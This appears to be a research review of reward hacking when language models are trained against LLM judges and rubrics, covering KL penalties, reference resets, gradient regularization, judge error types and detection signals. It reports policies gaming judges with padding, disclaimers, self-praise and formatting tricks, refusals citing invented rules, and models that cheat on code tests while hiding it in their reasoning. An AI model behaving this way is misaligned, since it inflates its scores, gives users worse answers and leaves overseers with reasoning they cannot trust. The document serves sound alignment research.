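| Policy | 0.5B and 1.5B | 8B |
| Judge | 1.5B, writes a short verdict first | 14B, gives a grade directly |
| Does the judge see a correct answer? | Yes | No |
| Measure of quality | Correct final answers | Grades from a stronger judge |
| Penalty coefficients above zero | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Does training divide rewards by their standard deviation? | No | Yes |

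The sweep covers only the non-reasoning judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write refusals that cite invented rules, and whether a KL penalty would have prevented this is untested.

### How much more the exploit earns

One likely factor is the gap in reward between an exploit and a good answer. The math judge is given the correct answer, so a correct response can earn the maximum reward, which an exploit can at best match. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses. Stray brackets therefore add little reward for a policy that can solve most of the problems, and they stay rare.

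The chat judge has no correct answer to compare with. Its grades for ordinary responses started below the maximum of 9 and rose to it during training. If good answers typically earn a 7 and an exploit earns a 9, the penalty has to outweigh two grade points on nearly every prompt. The same reasoning could explain why the penalty did so little for the smaller math policy, which solves fewer problems. On many prompts its ordinary answers earn low marks, so an exploit raises the reward much more. This is conjecture, since neither team measured the gap between the rewards for ordinary answers and exploits.

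A small experiment supports part of it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer to each problem, and rewarded both equally. Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers in the starting model, and this share is exactly the same at the KL-penalized optimum.

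Ordinary training raised or lowered the share, depending on which wrong answers the checker accepted. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share fell to 2.5%. All the problems train the same weights, so when the checker rejected a given wrong answer on 63 problems, the network learned to avoid it on the remaining one as well. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, nothing trained the network to avoid it, and under GRPO the share rose by 66 percentage points.

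The penalty pulls the share back toward its starting value in both cases. This helps when the same error works on every prompt, but it also preserves some of the error when training would have removed it. When each problem had a different wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. Brackets and tags that confuse a judge probably work on almost any math problem, so the penalty would be more likely to help in the 1.5-billion-parameter run.

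### The real strength of the same β

The coefficients in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used GRPO with its division by the standard deviation and Ackermann and colleagues did not.

In the math runs, correctness was worth up to 2 points. Suppose an exploit earns 0.5 more than the average ordinary response. With β = 0.05, the plain formula multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000, so an exploit that starts at one in a million stays rare. If ordinary responses earn nothing and the exploit earns the full 2 points, the factor is $e^{40}$, more than $10^{17}$, and the penalty offers practically no protection.

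In the chat runs, the grades are scaled by their standard deviation. If a fraction $p$ of a group's responses are exploits that all get one grade, and the rest are ordinary responses that all get another, the two grades are $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ standard deviations apart, which is always at least 2. Even the strongest penalty in the sweep, β = 0.1, then allows the exploit's odds to grow by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Other variation in the grades would reduce this factor, but GRPO's approximate penalty would restrain the exploit less than the formula assumes.

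A coefficient of 0.05 in the math runs could therefore be a stronger restraint than 0.1 in the chat runs. The sweep may have covered only penalties that were too weak. A larger one might have stopped the hacking, though it would probably have lowered quality, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Testing this explanation would require knowing both the exploit's starting probability and the spread of rewards within groups, and no published sweep reports both.

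### How close the exploit is to the reference model

A KL penalty also protects less against an exploit that the reference model already produces fairly often. In preliminary experiments from June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute trained 32-billion-parameter models on programming problems that they solved less than 2% of the time. It made exploits easy to find by describing three ways of cheating the tests in the instructions, while asking the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat both with no KL penalty and with a coefficient of 0.02.

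The grader here was a flawed test suite, not a judge, but the penalty works the same way. A model that has just read how to cheat needs only a small change in its probabilities to do it. Phrases such as "Thought Process:", which fooled the judge in Zhao and colleagues' run despite a coefficient of 0.01, are also common in ordinary responses. The next section describes a policy trained on rubrics that exploited its judge at the same coefficient. The brackets and invented tags on GSM8K were probably much less common at the start of training. Liu and colleagues published detailed examples of exploits only for reasoning judges, so it is hard to tell how far the exploits in their KL sweep were from the reference model.

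### When the runs are compared

The math results come from the end of training. In the smaller policy's run without a penalty, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score stayed high, so an earlier checkpoint would have had much higher accuracy. If the larger policy followed the same course, stopping sooner could have avoided some of its collapse.

Ackermann and colleagues did not compare their math policies at equal KL distances, so their result is compatible with the 2022 experiments, in which the penalty acted like early stopping. It shows that the penalty can prevent a collapse within a fixed training run, but not whether the penalty does anything that stopping the run early wouldn't.

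Their chat experiments suggest that it can. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the instructions in AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing RLHF methods, and used early stopping in every setting. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons with the dataset's answers when trained without a penalty and 52.8% when trained with one. If the penalty had acted only as early stopping, the two win rates should have been about equal. But the comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because the researchers tried two coefficients for it and kept the better one.

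A KL penalty below the threshold only delays an exploit, so a policy that looks safe after a short training run may fail in a longer one. Nobody has shown whether the penalized math policy would have kept its accuracy if training had continued.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A training program can apply the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. PPO usually subtracts β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's from the reward, then normalizes the result. GRPO normalizes the reward without the penalty and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term.

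GRPO's version of the KL penalty pulls too weakly on responses that have become much more probable. According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (by a different Liu et al.), its pull on responses that have become far less probable can also grow strong enough to destabilize training.

The placement of the KL penalty also determines how normalization affects it. If the penalty is part of the reward, normalization scales both together, so β keeps its strength relative to the reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where normalization scales only the reward, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward as the rewards in a group become more alike.

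A third version, used in some programs, minimizes the log-ratio itself as a loss. The average of this loss is the KL divergence, but its expected gradient is zero, so it doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the derivative, and the gradient of the policy's own log-probability averages to zero across samples. In a test on math problems, training curves with this loss were nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty. A developer who used it could conclude that KL penalties don't prevent exploitation, even though the run had no working penalty.

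The same team compared GRPO's penalty with the loss they recommend, half the squared log-ratio. With a 1.5-billion-parameter math model and a coefficient of 0.5, the recommended loss kept the policy closer to the reference model and made the rewards vary less. The rewards in those runs came from rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better gradient would protect a judge from exploitation.

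The placement of the KL penalty can't by itself explain why the math and chat experiments disagree, since both put it in the loss. Moving the penalty to the reward might not stop the exploitation, since Gao and colleagues got their negative result using PPO with the penalty in the reward.

### A side effect on written reasoning

Adding a KL penalty to limit exploitation could make the remaining exploitation harder to notice by reading the model's reasoning. In three pairs of UK AISI runs with Olmo-3-32B, policies trained with the penalty more often cheated in their code without mentioning it in the reasoning they wrote beforehand. With Qwen-2.5-32B, such mismatches between reasoning and code rose from about 70% of cases to nearly 100%. The researchers suspect that the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward the reference model's usual problem-solving text, while the reward preserves the cheating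 in the code. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatches.

### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues tested two alternatives to a fixed KL penalty. The first keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Iterative GRPO does this too, but it also retrains the reward model, which stays fixed here.

On paper, resets only weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum in each round, every round multiplies the previous policy by the same factor:

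$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

After $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$, the policy is the same as after a single round with coefficient $\beta/k$. Five rounds at 0.3 are equivalent to one at 0.06, and with enough rounds, an exploit would become more likely than a good answer whenever its reward is higher.

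Resets did better in practice than this calculation predicts. The researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a larger one as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
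| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, the researchers compared reference resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets did. Resets gave higher gold scores than any fixed β at comparable KL distances, which is further evidence that the direction of drift matters as well as its size.

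According to the researchers, resetting the reference helps because each round continues after the reward stops rising. At each reset, the gradient becomes large and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next round starts from a region where the reward is more trustworthy. Longer rounds generally work better but take too much compute, so the researchers reset the reference every 200 steps.

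### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

The second alternative drops the KL penalty and discourages large gradients directly. *Gradient regularization* maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \gamma\, \big\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \big\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularization. The gradient is small where a slight change to the weights barely changes the reward, so the extra term favors flat regions over narrow peaks.

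Computing its derivative exactly would be expensive, so the method estimates it in three steps:

1. It computes the ordinary gradient on a batch of responses.
2. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward and computes the gradient again on the same responses.
3. It restores the weights and adds a multiple of the difference between the two gradients to the first one.

In the math runs, the multiple was one, so the published procedure amounts to updating the original weights with the second gradient. The policy learns from what would improve a slightly worse version of itself, so a reward that disappears after such a small change in the weights has little influence. The extra computation takes little time compared with generating the responses. In one set of runs, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

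The argument for flat regions rests on the assumption that similar responses deserve similar rewards. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, the scores must then be wrong. Suppose the true rewards of responses within some distance of each other differ by at most $a$, but the proxy's scores differ by more than $K$, where $K > a$, for a fraction $P$ of all pairs the policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the smallest possible loss by at least

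$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(a)\big)^2\, P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $a = 0.5$, $K = 2$ and $P = 0.2$, the excess is at least 0.027, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for random guessing. A flatter optimum lowers the limit on how common such pairs can be.

The proof connecting flatness in the weights to flatness in the responses assumes that responses are continuous and normally distributed around a mean. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. The assumption about true rewards is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The theory covers only sharp errors, and the researchers warn that the method could favor a region that is flat but incorrect. A judge that consistently prefers longer answers might create such a region.

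Gradient regularization still did better than the KL penalty. On GSM8K with the judge, it brought the larger policy to 67.8% and the smaller one to 41.0%, compared with 55.5% and 24.2% for the penalty. It also raised accuracy with the rule, by 2.8 and 4.1 points over no regularization, so a small part of the improvement probably comes from better training in general. For the math runs, the researchers tuned neither method's coefficient, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and kept the higher one.

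On AlpacaFarm, where they tuned the strength of the methods in most cases, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final responses:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
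| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These figures don't rule out exploits that GPT-4.1 Nano shares with the reward model trained on its preferences. The researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with two other starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times, but with the most accurate reward model it scored 40.2%, below the 42.4% for resets. Gradient regularization's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak.

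On GSM8K, runs with gradient regularization and no KL penalty were less affected by the judge's errors than runs with the penalty. The missing penalty therefore partly explains why the ordinary KL-free policies collapsed, but gradient regularization also prevented the collapse and worked better than restoring the penalty.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight each response separately. An update does harm when the reward model gets the sign of an advantage wrong, because training then reinforces a response it should discourage. For each response, their method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign. If this distance is $\Delta$, the method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen for each batch. A response with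 $\Delta = 2\epsilon$ counts half as much as usual, and one with $\Delta$ below $\epsilon$ has its update reversed.

On summaries and AlpacaFarm, Ono and colleagues' method had the highest win rate under a gold reward model in most settings, in comparisons that included ordinary Dr. GRPO and an ensemble of reward models. Their formula needs a reward model whose final layer turns internal features into a score, so it doesn't apply directly to an LLM judge that writes out its grade.

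## Do rubrics and stronger judges remove the problem?

Gradient regularization and similar methods change how a policy learns from a flawed reward. Developers can also improve the reward by splitting the judge's task into narrow questions or using a stronger judge. Both measures help, but neither removes the problem. In the most detailed study so far, a strong judge gave far less undeserved credit than a weak one, but frontier models that compared answers without seeing the rubrics still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge.

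### From a checklist to a reward

To turn a judge's verdicts on a rubric's criteria into a single reward, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, take a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. One question in their dataset describes a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. Three of its seven criteria show how the formula works:

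| Criterion | Weight | Answer with only the dose | Answer with everything except the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 5/11 = 0.45 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

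The second answer leaves out the only thing the question asked for and still scores higher. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 for these three levels of importance in their training runs, and with those weights the two answers would tie.

They also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one grade from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted average. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on plain grades. But GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and the final test, so the test could not reveal whether the policy had learned to exploit that judge's errors. A relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to attribute to such exploitation.

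Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Chasing the Tail* that rubric rewards "substantially mitigate reward over-optimization". They attribute overoptimization to rewards that can't tell excellent responses from merely great ones, and design their rubrics to make that distinction.

### One policy, two judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the outcome depends on the judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) for each subject. gpt-oss-120b was also the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' chat experiments, where policies learned to get undeservedly high scores from it.

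Language models wrote the rubrics, as *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Several models draft criteria, each given a sample response, and a model merges the drafts. A further step examines two of the best responses and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained policies against the same rubrics but took no part in training. A criterion counted toward the panel's reward only if all three models accepted it. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

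All of these runs had a KL penalty, with β = 0.01, so any exploitation happened despite it. By the idealized formula, this penalty would do little under GRPO. For example, if a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria and the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, wrongly crediting a response with one criterion can multiply its odds by about $e^{38}$, or more than $10^{16}$. Mahmoud and colleagues did no runs without the penalty, so they couldn't measure how much difference it made.

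### Measuring undeserved credit

When the training judge's reward rises, some of the rise may be real improvement and some may come from the judge's errors. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

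The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
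|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Stays within 15–21% | Stays within 19–28% |

The increase in the rate is more informative than its level. A judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will newly credit some of them at every checkpoint, even if the policy hasn't changed, so part of the rate is noise. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer while errors stay as frequent. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then leveled off and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Late in the run, most of what the weak judge counted as progress was error by the panel's standard.

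Under the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together and the exploitation rate did not trend upward. The panel still rejected about a fifth of the newly credited criteria.

HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided an outside check. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then declined to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. By this measure, the weak judge's policy was therefore overoptimized but remained clearly better than the untrained model. Its decline was much milder than the collapses in the math and chat experiments with LLM judges.

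The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started with an exploitation rate near 39%, which rose by about 25 points, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel. As with the two policy sizes in Gao and colleagues' work, the larger policies produced better answers, but exploitation did not grow noticeably faster or slower.

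### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the errors into three families. The examples here are invented and use the bicarbonate question.

| Family | Share of errors | Example of undeserved credit |
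|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a time period, but the answer gives only the dose |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the danger of correcting too fast, but the answer only says to start with a partial dose |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a specific recommendation, but the answer only discusses bicarbonate in general |

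The judge's most common error, at 32.9%, was to mark a criterion as met when the response contained only one of two required elements. It did this even though its instructions said to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples. An explicit rule in the prompt was also not enough when Liu and colleagues tried to repair their gold judge.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both. These proportions also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one particular model. If so, a stronger judge should make every type of error less often but not eliminate any of them. However, GPT-5.4 was on the panel and also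 described the errors, so the categories depend partly on how it interpreted the criteria.

### When the judge is right but the answer is worse

Even a perfect judge can only check what the rubric contains. A policy can meet more criteria and still get worse in ways that no criterion mentions. The exploitation rate can't detect this, because the panel grades with the same rubric as the training judge.

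Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same panel of three frontier models compare the trained and untrained policies with and without the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel favored the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but favored the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

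| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Conciseness fell the most, but the drop in factual correctness is more worrying in medicine. In the rating instructions, a score of 5 means one or two wrong claims and a score of 3 means three or four, so the policy was making roughly one more error per answer.

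These ratings also depend on the instructions. The prompt for the rubric-free comparison told the models to penalize padding and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who values thoroughness more might prefer the trained policy more often. On HealthBench's questions, where the trained policy's answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

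Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

### Why more credit can mean lower quality

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on including content. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way in which it could mislead or ramble. The *RubricHub* procedure probably adds to the imbalance, since its last step is to identify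 what the best responses have and others lack.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Credit for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a standard warning can earn it on almost any medical question. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

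The researchers then compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints, so that differences in prompt difficulty would not distort the result. Answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01), which suggests that longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

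These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Length, rubric scores and errors all rose as training continued, so a shared cause could link them. Testing whether the imbalance causes the harm requires changing the rubric and training again. Gunjal and colleagues had made one such change, removing the criteria about pitfalls, and their HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. But a language model wrote their pitfalls, which may have been too generic to matter. Many also worked as presence criteria, because the instructions for writing them suggested the form "Does not mention ...", which penalizes an omission and so rewards a mention.

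*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports more direct tests. Its main medical experiments trained Qwen3-4B on *RubricHub*'s medical prompts without a KL penalty and with a different judge, running each setting with three random seeds. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

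| Medical training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted average of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the maximum response length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same, with triple weight on critical criteria and other weight changes | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same, with one added criterion about staying on topic and suiting the user | 33.7 | 34.2 |
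| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

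*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to summing separate credits, which lets easy points make up for an essential item that is missing, as in the bicarbonate example. In the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

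The added criterion recovered nearly as much, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation too. It requires something the original rubric left out and closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Combining it with the single overall grade brought appropriateness to 44.1, still 10 points below the untrained model. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but even together they don't account for the whole decline. Other researchers have tried repairing rubrics before training (*RubricArmor*, 2026) or leaving out random criteria at each step (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026).

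The same experiments varied the KL penalty. At β = 0.01, the value Mahmoud and colleagues used, appropriateness was 27.9, barely above its level without a penalty, and most of the coverage gain disappeared. At β = 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but the policy lost two-thirds of its coverage gain, scoring only 28.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty helped only by nearly stopping the policy from learning. Stopping early would also be difficult, because in a repeat of the run without a penalty, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps.

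The harm varies by subject. In a separate test that used the same four general criteria for every subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. It is still unclear why writing improved.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares the policy with itself. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Then they compute how probable the policy finds each response without the rubric and with it:

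$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{T}\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is $\log(0.4/0.5)$, or −0.22. A value closer to zero means that the policy, without seeing the rubric, has come closer to writing as it would with the rubric in view. The negative of $\Delta$ estimates a KL divergence per token, but between two uses of the current policy, so it doesn't measure drift from the reference model.

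Rubric-guided responses are a useful target for comparison because a model does much better when it can see the rubric. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model a reward of 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. Under the weak judge, training never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38, while the reward with the rubric held steady between 0.75 and 0.83.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate when the panel's reward had peaked. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, $\Delta$ peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's reward. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, it peaked 75 steps earlier. Stopping at the peak in $\Delta$ would have lost at most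 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing the checkpoint by the training judge's reward. The difference is small because the panel's reward declined only slightly after its peak.

The signal can show when training with a weak judge has stopped improving how well the policy satisfies the rubric, but it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept moving toward zero until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have kept training even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model.

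*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) turns the same idea into a training method. The policy learns, token by token, to imitate a frozen copy of the starting model that can see the rubric, so training needs no judge. Across four models, rubric scores rose by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a stronger judge, GRPO outperformed self-distillation in some settings. The method avoids a training judge's errors, but rubric scores can't show whether it also avoids the loss of quality seen in rubric-free comparisons.

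### The limits of the panel and of single runs

The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study consists of language models, which may share errors with the training judges. The researchers checked it against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria and equals 100 for a perfect match. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts had used other rubrics to mark answers from older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't cover the unusual answers that training produced.

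The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the errors attributed to it may be the panel's. This makes the steady 15–28% exploitation rate under that judge uncertain. The rise under the weak judge is more reliable, because a constant error rate in the panel would not produce a trend.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting, so they could estimate how much results vary between test prompts but not between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports experiments with three seeds, which make chance an unlikely explanation for the medical result. Appropriateness ranged from 24.3 to 28.4 after ordinary rubric training, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and two rubric-free judges both preferred the untrained model. The same judges disagreed in science, where GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%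 of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

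## Which weaknesses of a judge does training find, and can that be predicted or detected?

Most LLM judges have several weaknesses, but a policy in training doesn't exploit all of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge so they could tell when exploitation began. Lyu and colleagues measured flaws that judges already have and predicted which one a policy would exploit first. Their results suggest that a policy first exploits weaknesses it already triggered fairly often before training. The first exploit is therefore fairly predictable, but later ones are less so.

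### A judge with a planted bias

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which errors a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang and colleagues' environment, CHERRL, gets around this by building the training reward from two judges:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, from 0 to 1. The second judge only checks whether the response has a chosen feature, and $b$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments, so an answer that had the feature and a clean score of 0.5 got the same reward as a perfect answer without the feature.

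Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either HealthBench's medical conversations or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The researchers tried four biases on each dataset:

- *Lexical*: certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- *Tone*: blessings and warm closing remarks.
- *Self-praise*: statements that the response is good or meets the user's needs.
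- *Format*: a rigid three-part structure.

The paper describes the training objective in general terms as KL-regularized but gives no coefficient. The runs therefore aren't evidence of what a KL penalty does, and they can't be counted as KL-free.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation by two conditions. The average bonus must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which means that 16% to 24% of responses earn it. The feature must also appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with a total reward of 0.99 or more. They smooth both measures over five steps, find the first step that meets both conditions for each of the 12 pairs of thresholds, and take the most common step as the onset. This onset marks the spread of the feature, and quality may decline later because neither condition requires the clean score to fall.

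### What the policies found, and when

Policies exploited the planted bias in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Bias | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
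| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Format | No exploitation | |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No exploitation | |

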